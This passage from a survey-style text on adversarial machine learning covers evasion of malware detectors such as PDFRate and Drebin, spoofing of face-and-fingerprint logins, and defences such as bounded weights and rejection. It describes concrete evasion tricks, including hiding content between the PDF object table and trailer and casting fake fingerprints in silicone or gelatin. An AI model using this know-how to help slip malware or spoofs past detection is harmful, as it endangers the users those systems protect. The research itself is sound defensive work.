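The researchers attacked linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel and neural networks with one hidden layer, each with several settings. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed. With roughly 250 legitimate files in each test set, 0.5% is about one file, so small differences between the curves mean little.

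An attacker with perfect knowledge had these results:

| Classifier | Without the density term | With the density term (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Evaded almost every time after 5 to 10 added keywords | Evaded less often for the same number of keywords |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Evaded, but harder to evade than the linear SVM | Evaded much more often when γ = 1 |
| Neural network | Seemed much harder to evade than the SVMs, because the attack stopped early on most files | Evaded much more often |

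Against the linear SVM, the attacker kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized. The attacks also often added /Comment, /OpenAction and /PageLayout, which appeared mainly in legitimate files in this collection. An attacker can add these keywords by inserting comments, harmless actions or extra pages.

The neural networks did well at first because their discriminant functions were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the attack stopped after a few steps without finding a direction of descent. Adding the density term gave it a direction to follow, and the same networks became much easier to evade, so their good results had come from a weakness in the attack. The attacker could also avoid part of the problem by minimising the output unit's weighted sum before the network squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. That sum is lowest exactly where g is lowest,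 and its gradient does not contain the factor g(1 − g).

Limiting the attacker's knowledge made surprisingly little difference. She trained her surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the designer used, and labelled them with the real classifier's answers. Without the density term, she succeeded only slightly less often than with perfect knowledge. Training it on the true labels worked about as well, because the real classifiers made so few mistakes on unaltered files. With the density term, the neural networks again became easier to evade, but Biggio and colleagues found no significant improvement against the RBF SVM. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a later survey by three members of the team, reports that with limited knowledge, evading most of the classifiers took 30 to 40 added keywords, and that all of them failed completely as the number grew.

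These results show that a nonlinear kernel is not enough to protect a classifier, though it can help, since evading the RBF SVM took more changes than evading the linear one. But the experiment used a different detector from the test that had produced the 0.025% figure. Its features were keyword counts, so an attacker could add the same useful keyword repeatedly. The earlier detector recorded only whether a path was present, so adding the same path twice had no further effect.

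Later researchers did evade Hidost, which was developed from that earlier detector. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a file, queries the detector, and keeps the most promising variants. This attack could also delete objects, so it was stronger than the add-only attack Šrndić and Laskov had considered.

Another limitation of the 2013 experiment is that the researchers altered only feature vectors and did not build the corresponding PDF files. They expected building the files to be straightforward when the features were keyword counts. It is harder with many other features, because an attacker cannot change one without changing several more.

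### Attacking a detector in service

The next year, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov tried the gradient attack with real files on PDFRate, the online detector. PDFRate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the percentage of trees that classify a file as malicious. It uses 202 features, such as the length of the author's name and the number of fonts, and its designers had published descriptions of 135. The attackers could change 68 features, but could only increase 33 of those.

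They inserted new content by exploiting a difference between PDFRate and ordinary PDF readers. A reader starts at the end of the file, where a section called the trailer gives the location of a table of the file's objects. PDFRate scanned the file from beginning to end for certain patterns. The researchers put their content between the table and the trailer, where PDFRate counted it but readers skipped it. Wepawet, a separate analysis service, confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. The researchers admit that the insertions would be trivial to detect for anyone who knew where to look.

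The features were still hard to control. In one file, the attack required an author name with a length of zero that also contained 11 characters of various kinds, so the author name in the finished file had 11 characters. The attack also required a file size of −426,760 bytes, which the program ignored. The researchers made whatever changes were possible and hoped the result would be close enough.

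A random forest has no useful gradient, so the gradient attack, with its density term, used a surrogate SVM. A comparison attack copied the features of legitimate files. It tried 30 legitimate files for each malicious one and kept the version that did best against a classifier on the attacker's own computer.

They attacked with 100 malicious files from PDFRate's own training data, which should have been especially easy for it to recognise. Before the attack, 97 of them scored 100%. The median score then fell as follows:

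| What the attacker knew besides the features | Attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Copying | 42% |
| Nothing more | Gradient | 34% |
| The learning algorithm | Copying | 37% |
| The training data | Gradient | 29% |
| The algorithm and the training data | Copying | 28% |

PDFRate had no official threshold. If it had blocked files that scored above 50%, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have got through in every case except the copying attack with the least knowledge.

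The gradient attack worked even with a poor surrogate. When the attackers did not have PDFRate's training data, they trained a surrogate SVM on files they had collected themselves, and it classified only 61% of PDFRate's training files correctly. The attack moved every sample far into the surrogate's legitimate region but lowered PDFRate's scores only part of the way, which suggests that it transferred incompletely. Even so, attackers who knew only the features lowered the scores nearly as much as those who also knew the training data and algorithm.

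The success of copying is also evidence against the explanation Šrndić and Laskov gave in 2013. Copying had earlier failed against a different nonlinear classifier, but it reduced the scores of a random forest, which is also nonlinear, almost as much as the gradient attack did. The attackers had more freedom this time, since they could choose the best of 30 legitimate files and overwrite some features instead of only adding to them.

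The experiment also shows the value of building real files. PDFRate's designers had simulated an attack that gives the most important features random values typical of legitimate files. When Šrndić and Laskov repeated this attack on feature vectors, it greatly reduced accuracy. In real files, it had some effect when they changed one or two features and almost none when they tried to change more, because each change altered other features. A designer who tested only feature vectors would have overestimated this attack. The gradient attack and copying both still worked in real files.

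PDFRate's designers had proposed defending it by altering some of the malicious training files in the way they expected an attacker to. Šrndić and Laskov tested this defence on their own replica of the classifier. It worked well against the expected attack, but accuracy against copying was below 10%. When the researchers altered the training files by copying instead, the classifier resisted copying too. The defence therefore depends on predicting the attack correctly, which Šrndić and Laskov considered unrealistic in practice.

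## Designing classifiers to resist simulated attacks

PDFRate's designers had prepared it for one attack, and their defence failed against others. The Cagliari group mostly looked for defences that depend less on guessing the attack. Some limit how far a few changes to an input can move the classifier's score, some reject inputs unlike the training data, and others hide information that the attacker needs.

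### Spreading the weight over more features

A spammer who can change only a few words does best against a filter that relies on a few words, as with the two small spam filters with different weights. Globerson and Roweis warned in 2006 against giving any single feature too much weight, because a feature may also become unreliable when a sensor is faulty or the data changes. Kolcz and Teo's *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009) proposed rules of thumb for making a linear classifier's weights more even.

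The Cagliari researchers tried to get the same effect from ensembles, which combine the outputs of several classifiers. In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), they had already used mathematical models and the SpamAssassin filter to study why ensembles might be hard to evade. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010), Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested two standard ways of building an ensemble. Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of the training data, and the random subspace method gives each one a random subset of the features.

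Suppose "cheap" and "pills" usually appear together in spam. A filter that uses both words might learn weights of 3 and 1, while a second filter that uses only "pills" might learn 0 and 3. Their average has weights of 1.5 and 2, so an attacker who changes one word can now lower the score by at most 2 instead of 3. The average of linear classifiers is also a linear classifier, so the ensemble takes more work to train but runs as fast as a single filter.

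In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, a journal article of the same year, the researchers cautiously concluded that the results gave "some hints" that ensembles could be useful. A later test on Android malware, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, was more encouraging. The researchers averaged 50 linear SVMs, each trained on 80% of the training data and half of the features. The ensemble's largest weight was about 1, compared with 2.5 for a single SVM, and the ensemble also detected slightly more malware when there was no attack.

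Biggio and Roli warn that a badly combined ensemble of classifiers can be less secure than its members. For example, if a filter passes any email that at least one of its classifiers accepts, a spammer only has to fool the weakest one.

### How regularisation can make a classifier robust

For a linear classifier, a designer can use a short calculation to find out how even the weights should be and which attacks even weights can stop. The methods above do not provide this information.

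Let g(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and suppose a malicious sample has a positive score. If the attacker changes the sample by δ, the score changes by w·δ. She can make any change whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε, so the most she can lower the score is

ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is by definition the largest drop that a change of size 1 can cause, and it depends on how the designer measures size.

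Take a classifier with two weights, 4 and 3, and let ε be 1:

- If the limit applies to the total change, the attacker spends all of it on the first feature. The score drops by 4, the larger weight.
- If the limit applies to the straight-line distance, she divides the change in proportion to the weights, lowering the features by 0.8 and 0.6. The score drops by 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, which is also √(4² + 3²).
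- If she can change each feature by up to 1, she changes both by the full amount. The score drops by 4 + 3 = 7.

The classifier would therefore still label a sample with a score of 4.5 as malicious after the first attack, but not after the other two. The next table compares this classifier with two others whose weights also add up to 7.

| Limit on the attacker | Weights 7 and 0 | Weights 4 and 3 | Weights 3.5 and 3.5 |
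|---|---|---|---|
| Total change of 1 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Straight-line distance of 1 | 7 | 5 | 4.95 |
| Change of 1 in every feature | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Evenly distributed weights help most against an attacker who changes a few features a lot, but they make no difference here against one who can change every feature a little.

Designers can control the weights through regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to what the learning algorithm minimises. It is usually used to stop a classifier from fitting accidents in the training data. In her doctoral thesis at Cagliari, *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Demontis (2018) recommends choosing the penalty to match the expected attack. The designer should penalise the largest weight if the attacker is expected to change few features. The ordinary SVM already has the right penalty for an attacker who makes small changes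 to many features, with a limit on straight-line distance.

*Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that a suitable penalty drastically improved the security of linear classifiers, with supporting results on spam and PDF malware. It also recommends weighting errors on one class more heavily than errors on the other, but Demontis later called the benefit slight.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that regularisation can be exactly equivalent to training against an opponent. An SVM measures its errors with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y g(x)), where y is +1 for a malicious sample and −1 for a legitimate one. The loss is zero if a sample is on the correct side of the boundary with some margin to spare. Suppose an opponent may alter the training samples by a combined total of c, so that Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c, and the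 designer wants the weights with the lowest loss after the worst such alteration. Xu and colleagues showed that these are the weights that minimise

c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

which is the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty.

The proof uses the same calculation as the example with two weights. If the opponent uses her whole budget on one misclassified sample, its loss rises by exactly c‖w‖*. Dividing the budget among several samples cannot do more damage, because each sample's loss rises by at most its share of that amount. The theorem requires training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly, so that there is always a misclassified sample for her to choose. With an RBF kernel the training data are always separable, so the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case.

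The theorem is less reassuring for security than it first appears, because all the training samples share one budget. With 1,000 samples and a budget of 1, the opponent could move one sample by 1 or all of them by 0.001. A real spammer can alter every message she sends, and changing one does not limit how much she can change the next. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too pessimistic, since the combined change could then be 1,000 times as large. That objection is fair for random noise, but not for changes made by an attacker. The limit of ε‖w‖* on the drop in a single sample's score applies to each message separately, so it is more useful to a designer who expects evasion.

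### Bounded weights for Android malware

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* applied this reasoning to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that can run on the phone itself. Drebin looks for features such as requested permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses, and classifies the app with a linear SVM. An attacker usually wants to change as few features as possible, so the theory recommends keeping the largest weight small. The researchers directly constrained every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound during training.

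They chose the bounds by simulating attacks. For each candidate pair, they measured detection without an attack and added 0.01 times the average detection rate under attacks of increasing strength. They kept the multiplier small because they did not want to give up much ordinary accuracy.

The data consisted of 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, and the researchers kept the 10,000 most informative features. They simulated an attacker with perfect knowledge who could add any feature. The attacker could also remove features from the app's code, but not from its manifest, the file where an app declares its components and permissions.

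When each classifier was set to flag 1% of harmless apps, two changes reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, while the SVM with bounded weights fell to that rate after fifteen. The researchers describe this as about a tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5. The bounded SVM's largest weight was 0.5 on average, half that of the ensemble and a fifth that of the ordinary SVM. The simulated attack is the best possible one against a linear classifier with these features, so a better choice of changes would not have lowered the detection rates further.

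The bounds also made the attacker's changes harder to carry out. The best attack on the ordinary SVM mostly added harmless features, which an attacker can do with unused code or an extra permission. The best attack on the SVM with bounded weights mostly removed features typical of malware. To remove a call to a system function, the attacker has to encrypt the code that makes it, and a mistake may cause Android to close the app. The simulation changed only feature vectors, so it did not measure this difficulty.

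The main price is that the classifier needs many features. An ordinary SVM can ignore most of the 10,000, whereas one with tight bounds has to use a large number of them, which takes more memory and makes its decisions harder to explain. Detection without an attack was also slightly worse. Demontis proposed a compromise with the penalty

(1 − ρ) × (sum of the absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

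The first term pushes many weights to zero, and the second limits the largest weight. A designer who wants more security and can accept using more features chooses a larger ρ.

No choice of weights can help if the attacker changes so many features that malware looks the same as a harmless app. The researchers saw nearly this result in a simulated attack that imitated harmless apps. They also tried using only manifest features, which the attacker cannot remove, but this version detected significantly less malware even without an attack. They concede that the bounded SVM may still perform unsatisfactorily against well-informed attackers, and suggest retraining it often and varying the sources of its training data.

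### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with bounded weights still has a straight boundary, so it gives confident answers even in regions without training data, known as blind spots. An attack may end in one of these regions. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, tried to close them by drawing a tighter boundary around the legitimate samples.

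Their "one-and-a-half-class" classifier combines a two-class classifier, which learns the difference between legitimate and malicious samples, with a one-class classifier, which learns only what one class looks like. A malicious file that no longer resembles known malware may evade the two-class classifier, but a model of legitimate files can still flag it as unusual. The researchers report better security on spam and malware without a significant loss of accuracy. But the method depends on legitimate inputs staying much the same. If a company starts sending a new sort of newsletter, a filter with a tight boundary around known legitimate email may block it.

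Melis and colleagues used a simpler form of rejection for the iCub robot. Its vision system uses a deep neural network to turn a picture into 4,096 numbers, called deep features, from which linear classifiers compute a score for each known class. Melis and colleagues replaced these classifiers with SVMs that use an RBF kernel. Far from all the training examples, every kernel term is close to zero, so each score is close to its bias, and if the biases are negative, the scores are too. The system then rejected a picture if no class had a positive score, and the robot could ask a person what the object was.

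On the robot's pictures, rejection improved accuracy under attack in most of the tests. For small changes, accuracy was even higher than without an attack, probably because the altered pictures landed in blind spots and the robot rejected them. With larger changes the defence stopped working, because the deep features of an altered picture ended up among those of the wrong class, even though the picture still looked nothing like an object of that class.

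The researchers then made rejection stricter, so that each SVM missed 5% more of the pictures that belonged to its class. This improved security significantly, but the robot also misclassified more unaltered pictures. Those extra errors are acceptable if a person is present to answer questions, but they are a serious drawback if the robot has to work alone.

The result may also be somewhat too favourable. The simulated attack's objective was only to increase the wrong class's lead over the other classes, but an attacker also needs that class to have a positive score to get past the rejection rule. An attack that included this requirement might have needed smaller changes.

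Rejection could not fully protect the robot because the attack's tiny changes to a picture moved its deep features a long way. Melis and colleagues altered pictures by a straight-line distance of 10, far less than anyone could see. Random changes of this size moved the deep features by 0.022 on average, while changes chosen by the attack moved them by 2.386, over a hundred times as far. Changing only the final classifier cannot correct this, so they concluded that designers would have to retrain the deep network itself.

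Rejection can protect training data too. Designers can remove unusual samples before training, or use learning methods that are little affected by a few extreme samples. Biggio and Roli argue that a poisoned sample has to differ from the rest of the data to do any harm. But an attacker can also work gradually, like the one who uses a series of printed faces to shift the template in a face login.

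### Making decisions partly random

Another way to hinder an attacker is to make the classifier harder to learn about. In their 2008 paper *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed adding some randomness to an ensemble's decisions, which is a form of security by obscurity.

Suppose a designer trains five spam filters and picks one at random for each email. A message that three of them would pass gets through 60% of the time. A spammer who sees one test message arrive learns little, because the next copy may be blocked. She has to send many copies to find out whether a change to the message helped.

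How much this matters depends on how badly a failed attempt hurts the attacker. A spammer with a million addresses can accept losing 40% of her messages, but someone trying to break into a network may not be able to risk a 40% chance of discovery. If the filters are not equally good, choosing among them at random also sacrifices some accuracy, because the random choice performs only as well as their average. Ten years after the proposal, Biggio and Roli still considered it an open question how well randomness prevents an attacker from training a good surrogate.

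### Building the attacker into training

Designers can also use a model of the attacker during training. In *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011) trained classifiers using a model of how attacks change the data distribution, and tested the method on spam filtering and biometric login.

The earlier example of a login that checks a face and a fingerprint shows how this can help. The threshold was 100, and a fake fingerprint contributed a factor of 10,000. Suppose the designer assumes that 1% of impostors carry a perfect fake. A close match is then at most about 100 times more likely to come from the client than from an impostor, so its factor falls to about 99. The impostor's own face still contributes 1/20, which gives a total of about 5, and the login rejects her. Genuine users are worse off, however, because a good fingerprint can no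 longer make up for a poor picture of the face.

Game-theoretic methods go further by modelling how the attacker responds to the classifier. Globerson and Roweis, for example, used game theory to analyse which features a classifier relied on too heavily. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the designer looks for the classifier that does best against the most damaging response. Later researchers used games in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Some looked for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Others used a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. They proved the conditions under which such a game has exactly one equilibrium, usually assuming that each side knows everything about the other.

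Biggio and Roli object that real attacks, unlike board games, have no fixed rules, and that real attackers may not have the goals the game assumes. For instance, a designer might model a spammer who swaps words to get the lowest possible score, while the real spammer moves her text into a picture. Barth and colleagues had made a similar point about planners who are wrong about an attacker's motives. Biggio and Roli suggest checking the assumed goals against past attacks, so even this highly proactive method would be partly reactive.

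Solving the games can also take too much computing power when there are many features. Regularisation is a practical substitute in some cases, because it limits the attacker's worst response without simulating it.

### Testing defences against attackers who know them

A designer can make an attack fail without making the classifier safer. Suppose a malware detector's score varies smoothly from 0 to 1 and the designer rounds it to the nearest whole number. With a threshold of 0.5, every file gets the same label as before. But the gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attacker can get around it by training a surrogate with a smooth score, attacking the surrogate, and using the resulting files against the original detector.

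Several defences for deep networks had this weakness, including distillation, which trains a network on the confidence scores of another. Biggio and Roli report that attacks prepared on surrogates defeated distillation, and point out that the 2013 PDF experiment had already used surrogates in this way.

A proper test needs an adaptive attack, which the tester designs against the specific defence. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to get past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed security against an attacker with perfect knowledge, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and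 one partly.

They adapted the attack to each kind of masking. If a defence included a step without a useful gradient, they replaced that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many of them. Randomness that the attacker can average out gives little protection.

Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients. At each stage of training, it searches for the most damaging change to each example within a fixed limit, then trains the network on the altered examples. The limit applies to each example separately, so this is the harder problem that Xu and colleagues had avoided as too pessimistic. Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

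Adaptive testing became an accepted standard, but designers found it hard to apply to their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. A designer who has spent months building a defence may stop looking for attacks too early. Researchers testing safeguards for language models have since found that many also fail once attackers adapt.

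Image classifiers have become better at resisting simulated attacks, mainly through larger-scale adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when a standard set of attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They estimated that accuracy would level off at about 90% however large the networks became, and that people would do no better, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object. These figures apply only to this kind of change, and Scionis and colleagues found that classifiers can rank very differently under other kinds.

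## Whether simulated attacks resemble real ones

Withstanding simulated attacks makes a classifier safer in use only if those attacks at least partly resemble real ones. Biggio and colleagues' 2014 framework paper starts from the premise that nobody can predict how many attacks a classifier will face, or of what kinds, and it presents simulation as a "what-if analysis". Designers still need some idea of what attackers do to decide which attacks to simulate and which results justify a countermeasure.

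### Perfect fakes and real ones

Of the group's simulated attacks, the one on a login that checks a face and a fingerprint is the easiest to compare with reality, because researchers can make fakes and present them to a sensor. The framework paper assumed that every fake was perfect, which the group had already questioned. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) tested combined face-and-fingerprint systems on several datasets of real fakes. They confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to get in, but found that assuming a perfect fake can be too pessimistic.

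Akhtar's doctoral thesis at Cagliari, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012), explains how to make such fakes. A volunteer presses a finger into a plasticine-like mould, which the researcher fills with silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. An optical sensor scans the cast, and a matching program compares the scan with the volunteer's template. To fake a face, the researcher shows the camera the client's photo on a laptop screen. One of Akhtar's datasets used photos taken in much the same setting as a real login. Another used personal photos from 25 volunteers, like those an attacker might find on a social network. A third, public dataset used printed photos.

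The fingerprint method favours the attacker because it assumes that victims will press a finger into a mould for her, which few would do. In *Are spoofs from latent fingerprints a real threat* (2020), Casula, Orrù and colleagues later made fakes from photographs of latent prints, the marks that fingers leave on surfaces. They knew of only one earlier test with such fakes.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, compared five datasets of fake fingerprints and four of fake faces. The fakes' matching scores generally lay between those of ordinary impostors and those of genuine users, and they rarely matched the genuine ones. The researchers therefore modelled the score of a fake as a mixture:

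s_fake = α s_genuine + (1 − α) s_impostor

A perfect fake has α = 1 and a useless one has α = 0. Because some casts and photos turn out better than others, α varies from one fake to the next, and the researchers estimated its distribution for each technique:

| Fake | Average α | Probability that α exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint in silicone (2009 dataset) or alginate | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Fingerprint in gelatin | 0.23 | 12% |
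| Fingerprint in silicone (2011 dataset) or latex | 0.40 | 36% |
| Face from a personal photo, or a 3D mask | 0.38 | 0.01% |
| Face from a printed photo | 0.78 | 90% |
| Face on a laptop, photographed in the login setting | 0.91 | 99% |

The last column measures only the quality of the fakes. The share that a login would accept also depends on the threshold and the other trait.

In the earlier example, the impostor scored 0.1 for her fingerprint and 0.2 for her face, while the client scored 0.9 and 0.8. An average latex fake would raise the impostor's fingerprint score only to 0.42, but an average laptop photo would raise her face score to about 0.75. The perfect fake was therefore a fair approximation for a face photographed in the right setting, but not for fingerprints. Some fake fingerprints did score as well as real ones, so the averages understate the danger from an attacker who can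 make several casts and try them all.

According to Biggio and colleagues, α depends mainly on the attack technique and hardly at all on the sensor or matching program. Silicone appears in both the weakest and the strongest groups of fake fingerprints, so a designer who knows only what material an attacker will use cannot predict how good the fakes will be.

### Planning for the wrong fake

The researchers then tested their model on two newer datasets. One had fake fingerprints in five materials, including Play-Doh and a rubber called Ecoflex. The other had videos of fake faces, among them photos with holes cut for the eyes so that the attacker could blink. The researchers paired fingers and faces from different people at random to create "virtual" clients, and set each login to reject 2% of genuine users. The results for five ways of combining the two scores were as follows:

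| How the login combines the scores | Fake fingerprints accepted | Fake faces accepted | All impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them | 23% | 5% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio that ignores fakes | 38% | 3% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio designed for perfect fakes | 50% | 4% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio designed for the strongest fakes in the older data | 32% | 3% | 9% |
| SVM designed for the strongest fakes in the older data | 18% | 19% | 9% |

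The last column assumes that half of the impostors use no fake, a quarter fake the finger and a quarter fake the face.

The rule in the second row is the same kind as in the 2014 simulation, where perfect fakes succeeded about 70% of the time with fingerprints and 10% with faces. Real fakes succeeded roughly half as often with fingerprints and a third as often with faces, although the people, matching programs and thresholds were different.

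Preparing for perfect fakes made the login worse than ignoring fakes did, and multiplying the scores gave the best overall result. This ranking is uncertain because the acceptance rates for fake fingerprints had standard deviations of 12 to 28 percentage points across the 25 runs. Still, the figures don't support the idea that planning for the worst case is at least harmless.

Biggio and colleagues also used their model to predict a range of acceptance rates, and the rates for the new fakes almost always fell within it. This test was easy to pass, because the simulated fakes ranged from nearly useless to nearly perfect. Predictions for a single scenario were less reliable. Against the likelihood ratio that ignores fakes, simulations of the strongest older fakes gave acceptance rates of 42% for fingerprints and 52% for faces. The rates for the new fakes were 38% for fingerprints and 3% for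 faces.

### Restrictions that real attackers do not face

The biometric experiments tested how well attackers could carry out an attack that researchers had already identified. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether researchers were studying the right attacks. They criticised papers that claimed to improve security by defending classifiers against small changes to an input, arguing that most of these papers study "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. In a typical paper, the attacker receives a picture she did not choose and may alter it only slightly.

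They distinguished five sets of rules, from the most to the least restrictive:

- The attacker must alter a given input so slightly that nobody can tell it from the original.
- She may alter a given input visibly, as long as its content survives.
- She may submit any input that looks real to people.
- She may submit any input with the required content or function, such as malware that still works.
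- She may submit anything at all.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that compares her stream with the original, but she can change the picture visibly. Her viewers want her to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Pirates use both methods, and a test that allowed only invisible changes would miss them.

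Plausible cases in which an attacker must avoid suspicion are harder to construct. Gilmer and colleagues considered a television advertisement with a hidden command that makes a voice assistant buy something. Secrecy matters here only if somebody is in the room and the assistant doesn't confirm the order aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind an audible confirmation has little reason to disguise the command.

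The researchers asked anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of an attacker bound by those rules. They explicitly exempted some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion. For instance, they accepted one spam study's limit on the number of changed features because the study gave a realistic justification for it. Much of the Cagliari group's work is on these applications, so the criticism mostly concerns the newer research on images.

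Real spammers, though, often have more freedom than the one in the group's simulations, who started with an existing email and changed a limited number of words. A real spammer can write a new advertisement for the same product. The fourth set of rules then applies, and it doesn't matter how much the new message differs from any earlier one.

### What attackers have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. The paper grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl that July, where participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

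Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

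Both searches could easily have missed a gradient attack. A successful evasion may go unnoticed, and then nobody reports it to a database. The phishing sample consisted of pages that left the detector uncertain, but the maximum-confidence attacks that the Cagliari group recommends simulating are meant to make a detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

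Their evidence on how much effort attacks take is more direct. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 but submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's method, even though it took nearly twice as many queries.

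Facebook's spam detection system shows why an attack on an isolated classifier may not work in practice. The system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including ones that depend on many queries. Deep learning is most useful at the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer, and she learns little from each attempt because the system doesn't respond immediately.

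Researchers rarely study such systems. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, and just three stated any cost in money.

These findings count more against using gradient attacks to predict real attacks than against simulating attacks in general. Attackers also get past classifiers by guessing, and designers can simulate that too, as the Cagliari group did when it tested SpamAssassin with obfuscation techniques copied from spammers.

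### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not overturned the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues, but it has added little direct evidence about attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detectors, says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent check on what attackers have done since 2022. It also argues that a real attacker has no access to a deployed model's gradients, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model.

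An attacker without access to a classifier can still compute gradients on a surrogate, as Šrndić and Laskov did against PDFRate. This weakens the objection that real attackers lack the access that simulated attacks assume. Their success shows that such an attack was possible, but not that any criminal would make the effort.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a reason to test with gradients even if attackers do not use them. An attacker could instead make random changes, see which worked best and continue from there. The paper assumes that she would otherwise follow the same strategy as its gradient attack, so gradients mainly save the tester time by identifying the most useful changes. The argument is convincing for an attacker who makes many small changes to a file, but it does not cover one who abandons the file and tries a different kind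 of attack.

### What practitioners report

At the Dagstuhl seminar, Kathrin Grosse, a researcher at Cagliari, presented two studies of people who work with machine learning in industry, one based on 15 interviews and the other on a survey of 139 people. *Security of Machine Learning*, the seminar's report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, records that both poisoning and evasion had occurred in practice, though neither seemed frequent. A third of those interviewed were concerned about such attacks.

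These reports are hard to interpret because participants often confused attacks on a model with other security failures, such as bypassed access controls. Some also found it hard to tell malicious failures from accidental ones, such as errors due to incomplete training data. The studies could therefore have overcounted or undercounted attacks.

Known cases of poisoning are also ambiguous. Biggio and Roli mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and made racist remarks until the company shut it down after 16 hours. Tay was not a pattern classifier, and its users did not need optimisation to corrupt it. Biggio and Roli also mention accusations, which Kaspersky Lab denied, that the antivirus company had poisoned rival products by submitting misleading samples to VirusTotal.

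Low concern among companies is not good evidence that attacks are rare. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. These organisations may also be unable to notice attacks.

The Dagstuhl participants partly blamed researchers, who mostly test on standard image collections far removed from systems in use. Companies seldom open their systems to outsiders, and researchers who test them without permission risk legal trouble. The reward is also small, because nobody can repeat the experiment once the company repairs the fault.

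### Whether a worst-case test bounds the damage

Defenders of proactive evaluation can reply that a designer does not need to know what attackers usually do, because a worst-case test bounds the damage whether the attacker guesses or uses the gradient.

This reply holds for a linear spam filter as long as the spammer only changes words. It is weaker for nonlinear classifiers, where even adaptive tests may miss the strongest attack, and it fails for any attacker who goes beyond the modelled limits.

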